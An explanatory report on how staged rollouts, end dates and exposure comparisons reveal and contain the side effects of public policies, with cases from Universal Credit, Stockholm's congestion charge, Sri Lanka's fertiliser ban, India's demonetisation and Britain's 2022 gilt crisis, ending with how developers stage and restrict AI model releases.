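Randomised saturation requires many areas. The 235 labour markets, divided evenly among five treatment shares, provide only 47 for each. The areas must also be fairly self-contained, or people treated in one city will take jobs in the next. The method would suit the cover-letter chatbot described earlier, whose advantage disappears once every applicant has one, only if applicants competed mostly within their own city.

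Universal Credit provides a weaker version of the same test. Amo-Agyei and colleagues found that each additional percentage point of residents claiming it was associated with a further rise in depression of 0.057 standard deviations. But these shares were not random. More people claim benefits where more people lose their jobs, and losing a job can itself cause depression. The study adjusted for unemployment in the wider district, but not in each small area.

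### How far apart should the waves be?

Suppose a government introduces a programme in four equal waves, three months apart, and the programme causes a harm that takes ten months to detect. The waves start in months 0, 3, 6 and 9, so the programme has reached everyone by the time the harm is detected. If the waves were a year apart, only the first would have started by then, and three-quarters of the population could still avoid the harm.

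Suppose a rollout has *k* equal waves that start *g* months apart, and harm is detected *L* months after the first wave starts. The number of waves that have started by then is *L* ÷ *g*, rounded down, plus one, up to a maximum of *k*. Dividing that number by *k* gives the share of people reached. The harm is confined to the first wave only if *g* is longer than *L*.

| Gap between waves | Months in which waves start | Reached by month 10 | Wait for the last group |
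|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0, 3, 6, 9 | 100% | 9 months |
| 4 months | 0, 4, 8, 12 | 75% | 1 year |
| 6 months | 0, 6, 12, 18 | 50% | 1½ years |
| 12 months | 0, 12, 24, 36 | 25% | 3 years |

The last column shows the drawback of caution, which is delay. If the programme is beneficial, yearly waves make a quarter of the population wait three years for it. Using fewer waves shortens the wait but puts more people in the first wave.

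Short gaps between waves also make harms harder to attribute to the intervention. If waves are three months apart and a harm takes ten months to appear, no comparison group is left by then, so analysts may not be able to tell the harm from the effects of a recession or a bad winter. Something close to this happened to the planned evaluations of Universal Credit.

The time needed to reach a decision adds to the lag. If a signal arrives in month 10 and ministers take three months to act on it, the lag is 13 months. By then, even with yearly waves, the second wave will have started and the programme will have reached half the population. A stopping rule agreed in advance would save most of those three months.

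A smaller first wave exposes fewer people, but it can lengthen the lag because a rare harm may not occur in a small group. Effects that depend on scale are even harder to detect. If wages or staffing change only once most of the country has joined, the lag does not begin with the first wave, and no amount of time between waves will reveal the problem early. Bringing a few self-contained areas to full coverage at the start, as in the French experiment, can reveal some of these effects sooner.

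The rule applies roughly to Universal Credit, which was introduced at a few jobcentres at a time instead of in large waves. At the early pace of 5 to 10 jobcentres a month, the rollout would have reached 50 to 100 of the 638 jobcentres (8% to 16%) during a ten-month lag. At the later pace of 55 a month, it would have reached 550 (86%). A ten-month lag is plausible for this reform because life satisfaction first clearly fell in the third quarter after the local rollout, and that quarter ended 9 to 12 months after the start. The number of people affected grew more slowly than these figures suggest, because only new claimants and people whose circumstances had changed moved to Universal Credit when it reached their jobcentre.

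Stopping a rollout before it reaches most people does little good if the organisation cannot go back to the old system. In June 2018 the National Audit Office judged that the Department for Work and Pensions had no realistic alternative to continuing with Universal Credit, even though 90% of eventual claimants had yet to move to it. By that April the full version was running in 258 jobcentres, two-fifths of the total, and 12,000 staff had changed how they worked. Returning to the old benefits would have meant reversing the changes to offices, software and staff routines.

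## Which interventions could be undone?

Undoing an intervention can mean repealing the rule, restoring the old way of working, or reversing its effects on people. A government can often repeal the rule without doing the other two.

### A road charge with an end date

In 2002 the mayor of Stockholm promised no road tolls before the next election. Her party, the Social Democrats, then needed the Greens' support to govern nationally, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charging. Between January and July 2006, drivers paid one to two euros each time they crossed the edge of the inner city on a weekday, up to six euros a day.

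Planners of Stockholm's congestion charge trial aimed to cut traffic across the charging boundary by 10–15%. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that some people doubted drivers would change their behaviour for a trial of only seven months. Traffic fell by about 22% and congestion by 30–50%. Almost 30 reports evaluated the effects, including those on air quality, road safety and shops.

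The charge ended on 31 July, as planned, and the trial left little harm to undo. Traffic quickly returned almost to its old level, but stayed 5–10% lower than in 2005, probably because some drivers had formed new habits. Roadworks and faulty measuring equipment make that figure uncertain.

Opponents had asked for a referendum, confident of winning, but it took place in September 2006, after the trial, when voters had lived both with and without the charge. Support had been only 43% just before the trial (Harvard Graduate School of Design, 2020), but 53% voted to keep the charge. Counting the separate votes held in some suburbs would give a majority against, but only suburbs where polls already showed opposition held them. The parties that had opposed the charge won the elections held at the same time, but they respected the result and brought the charge back in August 2007.

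### A winter of dark mornings

In December 1973, during an energy shortage, the US Congress put most of the country on year-round daylight saving time, starting on 6 January 1974. President Nixon expected this to save the equivalent of 150,000 barrels of oil a day in winter. Setting clocks an hour ahead made evenings lighter but mornings darker.

According to PolitiFact, the first sign of trouble came within weeks, when eight children died in Florida in less than a month, compared with two in the same period a year earlier. A state official blamed six of the deaths on the darkness on the way to school. By early February, members of Congress were calling for repeal. Medical Xpress (2022) cites New York Times figures showing that approval fell from 79% in December to 42% in February. The fall may have been smaller, since Gallup found only 57% support shortly before the law passed.

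The official evidence was much less clear. The White House's *1974/10/05 HR16102 Daylight Savings Time* (1974), a file on the bill that ended the experiment, contains the Transportation Department's interim findings from June. Electricity use probably fell by about 0.75% in January and February, but the department could not reliably separate the effects of the clock change from those of petrol shortages and lower speed limits. In February more schoolchildren died between 6 and 9 a.m. than a year earlier, but fewer died in the early evening. Newspapers could name children killed on dark mornings, but nobody could identify those who survived because the evenings were lighter.

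A House committee acknowledged that getting better data would take another winter of daylight saving, but it gave more weight to the public's "distaste" for the dark months. Congress restored standard time for four months from 27 October 1974. The delay since February did little harm, because most of the country would have been on daylight saving time from late April to October anyway.

Public dislike is a legitimate reason to end an experiment, but ending the daylight saving time experiment early left its main questions open. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Daylight Saving Time Study* (1975) estimated an electricity saving of about 1% in March and April and found no special hazard to schoolchildren. The National Bureau of Standards reviewed the study and found no significant energy saving, according to the Congressional Research Service (2000). It did find a significant rise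 in morning deaths among schoolchildren, but could not attribute the rise to the time change. Congress was still debating the policy in July 2026, when the House voted 308–117 to make daylight saving time permanent, according to ABC News' *House passes bipartisan bill to make daylight saving time permanent* (2026). The Senate was unlikely to act before the end of the year, according to PBS News' *Senate is skeptical about making daylight saving time permanent despite Trump's pressure* (2026).

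### What an end date does

A programme with an end date written into law lapses unless someone assembles a majority to renew it, whereas a disappointing programme without one continues until someone assembles a majority to end it. Useful programmes can lapse too, as Stockholm's congestion charge did, and traffic came back for a year.

An end date also needs to fall after the evidence arrives. Congress called the daylight saving law a two-year trial, but it was due to expire on 27 April 1975, less than 16 months after it took effect. The final report was not due until 30 June, too late for Congress to use it in deciding whether to extend the law.

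### A ban lifted after sowing

On 6 May 2021 Sri Lanka banned imports of all chemical fertilisers. The president, Gotabaya Rajapaksa, wanted the whole country to switch to organic farming in a single season. The official reasons were health and the environment. But in *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare*, Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes (2023) consider a shortage of foreign currency the most pressing reason, since fertiliser imports cost about $400 million a year.

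Farmers gave an early warning. In a survey that Abeysinghe, Amarasekara and colleagues (2021) published that September, most farmers supported the move away from chemicals, but 85% expected a smaller harvest and most wanted more than a year to adapt. The government could also have compared the supply of organic fertiliser with the need for it, as California could have done with teachers. *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* found no scenario in which the country's organic fertiliser could have replaced chemical fertiliser.

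After protests, Sri Lanka's government rolled back its fertiliser ban in November, about six months after imposing it. Australia took years to end Robodebt, but Sri Lanka's quicker reversal still came after September, when farmers sow the main rice crop. Even after the repeal, little chemical fertiliser reached farms, according to The Business Post's *Fertiliser ban decimates Sri Lankan crops as government popularity ebbs*. The government also did not restore its fertiliser subsidies, according to Kynetec's *Impact Assessment Study of 2021 Ban on Conventional Pesticides and Fertilizers* (2022), which an association of pesticide makers paid for.

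Ghose and colleagues found that fertiliser imports had fallen by more than 99% four months into the ban and stayed low. Rice yields in the main season fell by about 32%, in both official statistics and satellite estimates, although farmers planted as much land as before. Exports by firms that relied on crops that need a lot of fertiliser fell by 33% relative to those of other agricultural exporters. Global Press Journal reports that rice imports rose from 15,770 tonnes in 2020 to 147,091 in 2021, with more than 90% of the 2021 total arriving in November and December.

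Using a model of the economy, Ghose and colleagues estimated that the ban caused an average loss equivalent to 1.5% of income, and 4–8% for farmers. The ban also failed to save foreign currency, because it reduced fertiliser imports by $11.5 million but agricultural exports by $137.7 million.

These estimates are less certain than the fall in yields, because Sri Lanka was already in an economic crisis. The currency shortage that led to the ban would have made fertiliser harder to import anyway, and world prices were rising. The model reproduces the whole rise in Sri Lanka's fertiliser price between 2019 and 2022, from $0.31 to $0.58 a kilo, so its estimates of the ban's damage include the effects of any part of the rise that came from world markets. But the largest fall in yields in the model is 14.3%, for potatoes, well below the fall measured for rice. The model may therefore understate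 the harm to rice farmers, who had also lost access to imported pesticides.

Some commentators blamed the ban for Sri Lanka's financial collapse in 2022. Land & Climate Review's *Why was organic policy blamed for Sri Lanka's financial crisis?* disputes this. The timing supports the magazine, since the currency shortage began before the ban, and a loss of 1.5% of income is too small to explain the collapse. But the ban did great damage to support for organic farming. The magazine cites a 2022 study in which only 1% of farmers wanted to farm entirely organically and most wanted to use only chemical fertiliser. Repealing the ban did not restore the goodwill that Abeysinghe and colleagues had found a year earlier.

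### When withdrawal does new harm

Withdrawing something people depend on is itself an intervention with side effects. OxyContin, a prescription painkiller that Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996, released an opioid over 12 hours, but users could get the whole dose at once by crushing the pill. In 2010 the company introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and that August it stopped supplying the old one. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% over the next few years.

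The change took effect everywhere at once, so there was no untouched state to serve as a comparison group. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, instead compared states by how common misuse had been before 2010. It ranged from 0.26% of people aged 12 and over in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island, and the new pill should have mattered most where misuse was highest. Their basic equation is

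*Y*ₛₜ = *α*ₛ + *γ*ₜ + *δ*ₜ*M*ₛ + *ε*ₛₜ

where *Y* is heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state *s* and year *t*, and *M* is the state's rate of misuse before 2010. The term *α* absorbs lasting differences between states, *γ* absorbs anything that affected all states in the same year, and *ε* is what remains unexplained. The result of interest is *δ*, the number of extra heroin deaths in each year that goes with one more percentage point of earlier misuse, measured relative to 2009.

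Before the change, *δ* was close to zero in every year, which means that heroin deaths had followed the same path in states with high and low misuse. It then rose sharply and kept rising. By 2013, in the simplest estimate, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000. By that estimate, the new pill would have added about two more deaths per 100,000 in Rhode Island than in Illinois. Alpert and colleagues also estimate that each percentage-point drop in misuse caused by the new pill led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000, and that the pill may explain as much as 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

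A rival explanation is that other measures against opioids pushed people towards heroin. But the result held when Alpert and colleagues allowed for state prescription-monitoring programmes and when they left out Florida, which had closed many clinics that prescribed opioids freely. Misuse of OxyContin also predicted the rise in heroin deaths, while misuse of painkillers in general did not. Other researchers object that heroin use was growing before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that deaths had risen slightly since 2007, but reply that this cannot explain why the trend changed so sharply in 2010.

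The 80% figure is less certain than the comparison between states, because it extrapolates from differences among states to the whole country. Alpert and colleagues also found no net effect on total overdose deaths, since fewer deaths from other opioids roughly offset the extra heroin deaths. This finding is also less certain, because deaths from other opioids had already been rising faster in states with high misuse.

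Misuse of OxyContin fell after its maker introduced a pill that was harder to abuse, but by 2013 researchers had reported more calls to poison centres about heroin. Anyone tracking only OxyContin would have missed that warning. The Food and Drug Administration nevertheless went on to encourage more abuse-deterrent pills. Bringing back the old pill would probably not have led heroin users to switch back, and would have restored the original danger. Alpert told the American Economic Association that treating addiction might work better than disrupting the supply of a single drug.

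### Why going back gets harder

A new system can be worth keeping even if building it was a mistake. Suppose a city spends 100 to replace a system that costs 12 a year to run with one that costs 10. Saving 2 a year is a poor return on 100, so the city should not have built the new system. But going back would not recover the 100, and the city would pay 2 more every year, plus the cost of rebuilding the old system.

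Lost skills also make an intervention harder to undo. A firm that replaces its translators with AI can cancel the software in a day, but the translators may have found other jobs by the time it does. Universal Credit was hard to reverse partly for this reason.

A change also creates groups that depend on it. Stockholm's congestion charge was easy to end during its trial but is much harder to end now, because after the referendum national and regional politicians agreed to spend the revenue on a new bypass. Anyone who wanted the road then had a reason to defend the charge. By 2014 its former opponents had agreed to increase it, and in 2016 the peak charge rose by 75%, according to *Long-term effects of the Swedish congestion charges* (2018).

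### Does easy reversal scare off investors?

Some economists see a danger in making reforms easy to undo. Suppose a firm can spend 100 on equipment that earns 25 a year for as long as a policy lasts. If there is a 10% chance at the end of each year that the government will cancel the policy, it will last ten years on average, and the firm can expect to earn 250. At 30%, the average falls to three and a third years and expected earnings to about 83, so the firm should not invest. If enough firms hold back, the reform fails for lack of investment and the government cancels it, as the firms feared.

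One way to keep a reform from being undone is to make cancelling it costly. In *International Organizations and Structural Reforms*, Galiani, Torre and Torrens (2015) model a country where groups that gain and groups that lose from reform compete for power, and where cancelling a reform costs both sides. If the cost is low, the country may go through repeated cycles of reform and cancellation. But they call deliberately raising the cost "risky". A severe crisis may force a cancellation anyway, at the higher cost. Their model also assumes that reforms benefit society as a whole, which can't be taken for granted with an untested intervention. If the intervention turns out to be harmful, a high cancellation cost prolongs the harm.

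Galiani and colleagues offer a theory with illustrations from Argentina, Brazil and Greece, but they don't measure how much investment is lost. The cases above give the worry only limited support. Stockholm's drivers responded at once to a charge that was due to end in seven months, though their response grew after the charge became permanent. Eliasson reports that a 1% rise in the charge reduced traffic by about 0.70% in 2006 and 0.85% from 2009. Some adjustments, such as changing jobs or moving house, probably make sense only when people expect a policy to last, so a short trial can understate the policy's effects.

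Sri Lanka's government, by contrast, set no end date for its ban, but farmers still could not use organic fertiliser that did not exist. Making a reform reversible can also help it start. Galiani and colleagues cite the economists Raquel Fernández and Dani Rodrik, who argue that people may reject a reform that would benefit most of them because they cannot tell in advance who will gain. A trial lets them find out, and Stockholm's trial raised support from a minority to a majority.

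A government can end a policy and still protect people who invested under it. Stockholm exempted cars that could run on alternative fuels from its congestion charge, and their share rose from 3% in 2006 to 15% in 2009, partly because of the exemption. Critics then questioned whether ethanol cars were good for the environment. The exemption ended for cars sold from 2009 onwards, but people who had already bought one stayed exempt until 2012.

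## What happens when a measure hits the whole economy at once?

A government can test a road charge in one city, but when a banknote stops being legal tender or interest rates jump, the effects reach the whole country at once. Officials then have no unaffected places for comparison and no later group to protect using lessons from the first. In the United States, India and Britain, they had to find side effects in other ways and limit the damage while it was happening.

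### American credit controls, 1980

In early 1980, American prices were rising by more than 10% a year. On 14 March, President Jimmy Carter used a 1969 law to let the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, restrict borrowing. The Federal Reserve asked banks to keep the year's loan growth between 6% and 9%. Lenders also had to deposit 15 cents with it, earning no interest, for every extra dollar of credit-card debt and certain personal loans. Loans for houses and cars were exempt.

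Schreft's *Credit Controls* reports that the deposit rule covered $184 billion of about $4 trillion in total credit, and that many economists considered the rule cosmetic. Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker did not expect it to matter for some time, because card borrowing peaks in November and December. In an interview quoted in Kling's *forgotten macroeconomic history*, he recalled that people instead cut up their cards and sent the pieces to the president as a patriotic duty.

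In an April poll, 58% of Americans said they were using credit cards less than the year before. Lenders added to the confusion by changing card terms, when they could simply have stopped accepting applications for a few months. A congressional survey of 96 cards found that issuers had added an annual fee to nearly half of them and applied new terms to existing debts on 86%. Schreft argues that households became unsure whether they could borrow in an emergency and saved more as a precaution.

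Officials had a warning within ten days, and arguably before they started:

| Date in 1980 | Information available | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Slowest two months of consumer credit growth since 1975; retail sales down 0.7% in February | Carter announced the controls four days later |
| 24 March | More applications for unemployment benefit | Controls stayed |
| Early April | Bank lending growing at under 3% a year in March, down from 15–20% | Technical changes only |
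| 22 April | Forecasts of a deeper slump and higher unemployment | Controls stayed |
| May | Interest rates falling by about one percentage point a week | Federal Reserve dropped one measure on 7 May and halved the deposit requirements on 22 May |
| June | Unemployment up 1.6 points in two months, the largest such rise on record | Federal Reserve announced the end of the controls on 3 July |

In April several members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee worried that a large fall in interest rates would look like a retreat from fighting inflation, which may explain why the controls stayed in place for another month. Lenders' first deposits on consumer credit were due on 22 May, the same day the Federal Reserve halved the requirement. Consumers had therefore cut their borrowing before lenders had to deposit anything.

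Preliminary figures showed output falling at an annual rate of 8.5% between April and June, but it is hard to tell how much of this the controls caused, because a recession had already begun in January. Schreft had no unaffected region to use as a comparison, so compared 1980 with earlier recessions instead. Consumer spending accounted for 79% of the shortfall in output, compared with an average of 35% in post-war recessions. That is consistent with a shock aimed at consumers, though high interest rates had also been discouraging them from spending. A simulation by the forecasting firm Data Resources estimated that the controls reduced output by $23 billion and employment by 300,000 person-years in the long run, with no effect on inflation.

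The recovery surprised officials as much as the fall had. Housing starts rose by 70% between May and September, and consumer credit began growing again as soon as the controls ended. Many lenders kept their new card fees. Frederick Schultz, the Federal Reserve's vice chairman, later said the board had misjudged the psychological effect of the programme, which reduced even the kinds of lending it had exempted.

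### India's banknotes, 2016

At 8:15 p.m. on 8 November 2016, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced on television that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. He wanted to expose untaxed wealth, reduce corruption and remove counterfeits. These notes made up 86% of the currency by value. To keep the plan secret, India's central bank had printed few replacements, so the supply of usable cash fell by 75% overnight.

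KCUR (2019) describes the first signs of harm, with millions of people leaving work to queue at banks and businesses collapsing because customers could not pay them. In November alone, the Reserve Bank issued 21 announcements changing the rules.

Official output figures, however, showed no clear break. About 81% of Indian workers are in the informal sector, which relies heavily on cash, but statisticians estimate that sector's quarterly growth mostly from data on larger, registered firms. A street trader could lose half her sales without the loss appearing in the figures. If her customers moved to a supermarket that took cards, measured output could even rise.

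Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues, in *Cash and the Economy*, found a way to measure the loss without an untouched district. New notes reached banks through about 4,000 secure stores called currency chests, which reported their flows to the Reserve Bank every day. For each district, the researchers calculated

*Z* = (new notes received + old small notes) ÷ (all notes held before the announcement)

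A district with *Z* = 0.42 had 42% of its former cash, which was the median in December 2016. A tenth of districts had 22% or less, and a tenth had 70% or more. The researchers then estimated

change in ln(*Y*) = *a* + *b* × ln(*Z*) + other factors

where *Y* is employment or the brightness of a district's lights at night, as measured by satellite, and ln is the natural logarithm. The number *b* is roughly the percentage change in *Y* that goes with a 1% change in cash. It was 0.034 for employment and 0.12 for night lights.

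The median district had 42% of a full supply of cash. Since ln(0.42) is −0.87, the estimates imply that employment, measured by a household survey, was about 3% lower than with a full supply, and light, measured by satellite, was about 10% lower. Earlier research across 188 countries suggests that output changes by about 0.3% for each 1% change in light, so output would have been about 3% lower, similar to the fall in employment.

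The method works only if the Reserve Bank did not send fewer notes to districts that were already heading into a slump. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues point out that very few officials knew of the plan beforehand, and none could have known exactly where the old notes were. Districts that later received little cash had followed the same trends as other districts until November. Card and mobile phone payments also grew faster where cash was scarcest, whereas an ordinary local slump would have reduced every kind of payment.

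Adding up the losses across districts gives a fall of 3.3% in employment and 3.6% in output. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues conclude that economic activity in November and December was lower by about 3% or more, which took at least two percentage points off the quarter's growth. They treat this as a minimum because districts with plenty of cash also sold less to customers in districts that were short of it, so comparing the two understates the harm. But almost every district lost a lot of cash, so the total depends on assuming that the same pattern would hold up to a full supply, which hardly any district had. If shortages of less than 10% did no harm, the loss of employment would be slightly smaller, at 3.0%.

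The damage faded as new notes arrived, and by June 2017 the median district had as much cash as before. The Reserve Bank had the chest records all along, but until the first quarter of 2017 it did not adjust its allocation to what districts had deposited and received. The full analysis appeared in September 2019. By then it was also clear that people had returned 99% of the old notes, so the surprise had destroyed very little hidden wealth.

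### British pension funds, 2022

Many British employers once promised their workers a fixed pension for life. When long-term interest rates fall, a pension scheme needs more money today to keep that promise. Schemes protected themselves by buying long-term UK government bonds (gilts), whose prices rise when rates fall. Schemes that were short of money also wanted to hold shares, which might grow faster. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds let them hold both by buying gilts with borrowed money.

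Suppose an LDI fund holds gilts worth £100, half of them bought with a loan. Its own capital is £50, so its leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, is 2. If gilts lose 10% of their value, the fund has £90 of gilts, £50 of debt and £40 of capital. To bring its leverage back to 2, it must sell £10 of gilts and use the money to repay debt. A fund with leverage of 4 would start with £25 of capital, and the same loss would force it to sell £30. In general, if prices fall by a fraction *f*, a fund that started with gilts worth *G* and leverage *L* must sell *f* × (*L* − 1) × *G* to restore its leverage. Funds that managed money for a single large scheme generally had leverage of 2 to 3, according to Hall (2023), while pooled funds for groups of smaller schemes had between 2 and 5, and sometimes more.

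On 23 September 2022 the British government announced a "growth plan" with large tax cuts and no forecast of how it would pay for them. Investors sold gilts, and a loop began:

1. Gilt prices fell, which is the same as saying that their yields, the interest they pay relative to their price, rose.
2. LDI funds lost capital, and the banks that had lent to them demanded more collateral.
3. The funds asked pension schemes for cash. The schemes often had assets, but pooled funds typically gave them a week or two to provide it, and prices were moving by the hour.
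4. Funds that did not get the cash in time had to sell gilts.
5. Those sales pushed prices down further, and the loop returned to its second step.

This effect emerged from each fund's sensible attempt to reduce its own risk. Most pension schemes were better off on paper, because higher interest rates had reduced the present value of the pensions they owed by more than they had lost on their assets.

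The Bank of England heard the first worries from LDI managers on the Friday of the announcement. Its deputy governor, Cunliffe (2022), described what followed in a letter to Parliament. By Monday evening, fund managers' reports implied forced sales of at least £50 billion, in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day. On Tuesday evening, several managers warned that their funds would probably have to start winding up the next morning. Staff designed a response overnight, and on Wednesday the Bank announced that it would buy long-term gilts. The 30-year yield, which had risen by well over a percentage point in a few days, fell by more than one point that day.

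The Bank of England said at the outset that its gilt purchases would end on 14 October. It priced them as a last resort and turned down many offers. In the first six auctions it accepted £3.7 billion of the £10.4 billion offered. It bought £19.3 billion over 13 working days, according to Breeden (2022), in *Risks from leverage*. Meanwhile, LDI funds raised more than £40 billion in cash and sold over £30 billion of gilts in a calmer market. Hauser (2023), in *Looking through a glass onion*, credits the deadline, which some people criticised at the time, with making pension schemes find the money. The Bank later sold all the gilts it had bought, within four working weeks.

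We can't be sure how bad things would have become without the Bank. Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told* reports that some people in the pensions industry rejected the idea that schemes might have collapsed on a large scale. But the Bank was trying to protect the gilt market, which could have broken down even if pension schemes survived.

### What the stress tests had missed

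A stress test estimates whether an institution would survive a particular shock. The Bank of England (2018) examined whether pension schemes and other investors could meet sudden demands for collateral on interest-rate derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on interest rates. It concluded that most had enough liquid assets and the risk of forced sales was "currently limited", but admitted that regulators lacked some of the data they needed.

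The 2018 test assumed that interest rates would rise by at most one percentage point. That looked severe at the time, because the largest daily rise in the 30-year gilt yield since 2000 had been 0.29 points. The test also covered the pension schemes that used the most derivatives, but the weakest point in 2022 was pooled funds, which served small schemes and made up only 10–15% of the LDI market. Cunliffe told MPs that the Bank had not stress-tested LDI funds themselves.

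The test's main weakness was that it took the shock as given and left out the further price falls caused by forced selling. A larger shock would not have fixed this. Suppose bad news lowers gilt prices by 10%, and each round of forced selling then lowers them by *k* times the previous fall. The total fall is 10% ÷ (1 − *k*), as long as *k* is below 1. If *k* is 0.5, prices fall by 20%, and if *k* is 0.8, they fall by 50%. Once *k* reaches 1, the selling does not stop by itself. Testing each institution separately amounts to setting *k* to zero, so every institution can pass even when their combined selling would put them at risk.

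Breeden also wants stress tests to cover ordinary procedures, such as how many days a scheme's trustees need to approve a payment. Many schemes would have passed a test of whether they had enough assets, but they could not get those assets to the funds in time.

### Can such changes come in stages?

None of these three shocks came in stages. China's price reforms suggest another way to stage a national change, by applying the new rule everywhere but only to additional output. Under the dual-track system, which the government extended across industry in the mid-1980s, a state factory still had to deliver its planned quota at the planned price, but it could sell anything beyond that at whatever price buyers would pay.

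Suppose a steel mill must deliver 100 tonnes to a tractor plant at a planned price of 50 a tonne, and an extra tonne would cost the mill 70 to make. At the planned price, the mill has no reason to make it. If the mill can sell the extra tonne on the market for 90, it will, and the tractor plant still gets its 100 tonnes at 50. *Reform without Losers* (Lau, Qian and Roland, 2000) argues that this is how China could gain from markets without making those who relied on the plan worse off. Market prices also showed officials every day what buyers would pay for one more tonne, a signal they had lacked during the Great Leap Forward.

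The government kept many quotas roughly fixed while production grew, so the planned share shrank, and by the mid-1990s market prices governed most trade. The system also let officials with access to goods at planned prices resell them at market prices, and anger at this profiteering contributed to the protests of 1989. But China's one attempt at a faster change failed within weeks. After its leaders announced in August 1988 that they would free most remaining prices, people emptied shops and withdrew their savings, and the leaders shelved the plan.

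Poland moved much faster. On 1 January 1990 it freed about 90% of prices, cut subsidies and opened the country to foreign trade. Prices rose by nearly 80% in January alone, but goods returned to the shops. Officially recorded output fell by nearly a fifth over two years before growth resumed in 1992, earlier than in most of the region.

The contrast does not prove that gradual reform is better. China was mostly rural, its farm workers could move into new factories, and its government remained firmly in control. Poland had an industrial economy with high inflation, and its trade with the Soviet bloc was collapsing. Part of Poland's fall in output was also in goods that nobody wanted.

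### The case for speed

Partial reform can do harm that neither the old system nor a complete reform would do. *The Transition to a Market Economy* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) shows how this happens when private firms may bid freely for materials but state firms must pay the official price. Suppose a tonne of steel is worth 100 to a state tractor plant, which may pay only the official price of 50. The same steel is worth 60 to a private fence-maker, who offers 55. If the mill can choose its customer, it sells to the fence-maker, and the country loses 40 in value on every tonne diverted. If the government had freed all prices at once, the tractor plant would have outbid the fence-maker.

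Murphy and his co-authors found this kind of diversion in the Soviet Union in the late 1980s, where suppliers increasingly ignored their planned deliveries. China avoided the worst of it by enforcing its quotas. A dual track therefore works only if the government is strong enough to maintain the old rules while it introduces the new ones. Several governments in Eastern Europe were no longer strong enough to do this.

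Slow reform also gives opponents time to organise. Leszek Balcerowicz, the finance minister who designed Poland's programme, argued that a new government has a short period in which the public will accept painful measures, and should use it. Opponents can include people who gained from the first reforms. In *Winners Take All*, the political scientist Joel Hellman (1998) found that these early winners often blocked further reform in post-communist countries because they were making money from the gap between controlled and free prices. This complicates Dewatripont and Roland's model, in which early reforms create supporters for later ones.

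When a government phases in a limit, the advance notice can do harm by setting off a rush for whatever will be limited. In December 1978, after an official publicly endorsed credit controls, a White House aide warned that companies would borrow as much as they could before the controls took effect.

But secrecy also causes problems, such as India's shortage of new notes. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues say their results support the view of the economist Kenneth Rogoff, who favours using less cash but wants governments to phase it out slowly and with plenty of notice.

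The case for speed is therefore strongest when a half-finished reform creates a gap that people can exploit and the government cannot police. It is weaker when the main obstacle is a practical shortage, such as too few printed banknotes or too little organic fertiliser, because announcing a change suddenly does not increase the supply.

### Watching and containing a shock that reaches everyone

Fast data helped in both the American and the British case, but the Federal Reserve took about eight weeks to start loosening its controls, while the Bank of England acted within five days. One reason is that the Bank knew why gilt yields were rising. A rise in yields may simply reflect economic news, and Hauser says that market data alone could not explain why prices were moving or what would happen next. To find out, staff had to ask fund managers what they would be forced to sell if yields rose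 further. The Federal Reserve could see that lending was slowing, but it could not easily tell whether the cause was a recession or an overreaction to its own announcement.

Preparation was another reason. After a similar rush for cash in March 2020, Hauser had helped lead an international group of central bankers that worked out how to intervene in a failing market. The British crisis did not match any scenario exactly, but the Bank already had a list of options and their risks. The Bank would have preferred to lend, for example, but LDI funds needed less debt, and many pension schemes could not borrow quickly enough.

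A temporary backstop like the Bank's purchases can stop a loop without reversing the policy that started it. It also puts public money at risk. The Treasury had to promise to cover losses on up to £100 billion of purchases. Investors who expect another rescue may take more risk next time. Regulators have since pressed LDI funds to hold larger reserves, but the same danger can arise in other funds. The Bank has warned that hedge funds with large debts now hold so many gilts that another sudden sell-off is possible, according to City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets*.

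When a measure affects everyone, researchers can still learn about its effects by comparing places or groups that were more and less exposed, as they did for India's cash shortage and the new OxyContin pill. Officials can prepare for such comparisons by recording, before a measure starts, which places or groups it will affect most. The records need to be detailed and updated often, and someone has to analyse them while the measure can still be changed. Even with good records, these comparisons miss any effect that is the same everywhere. For example, if Modi's announcement made all Indians equally nervous about spending, comparing districts would not reveal it.

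## How are AI systems released, watched and withdrawn today?

A new AI model can reach most of the world on its first day, so researchers have few places without it to use for comparison, as with India's banknote change. Developers can limit a release by giving only a few customers access at first, or by giving everyone access but blocking some of what the model can do. Most leading models run on computers the developer controls, so the developer can change or withdraw the models later.

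### Who gets a new model first

The American company Anthropic used both methods in 2026. In April it let only selected organisations use its model Claude Mythos. On 9 June it released two versions of one model, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software against attack. Fable 5 has much stricter safeguards and went to the general public.

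Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests and answers that could help with a cyberattack. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to also block many requests that are probably harmless. A user who finds a small gap in what they block then usually gets only something harmless, but programmers doing ordinary work have more requests refused.

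Anthropic staged its release by user and capability, but not by location. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 became available through Anthropic and several large cloud services on the same day. This was about two months after the restricted release in April. In the final weeks before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards.

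OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, takes different precautions with a model during research, use by its own staff and use by outsiders, and their strictness depends on what the model can do. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's own policy requires it to add stronger safeguards for a model with this rating.

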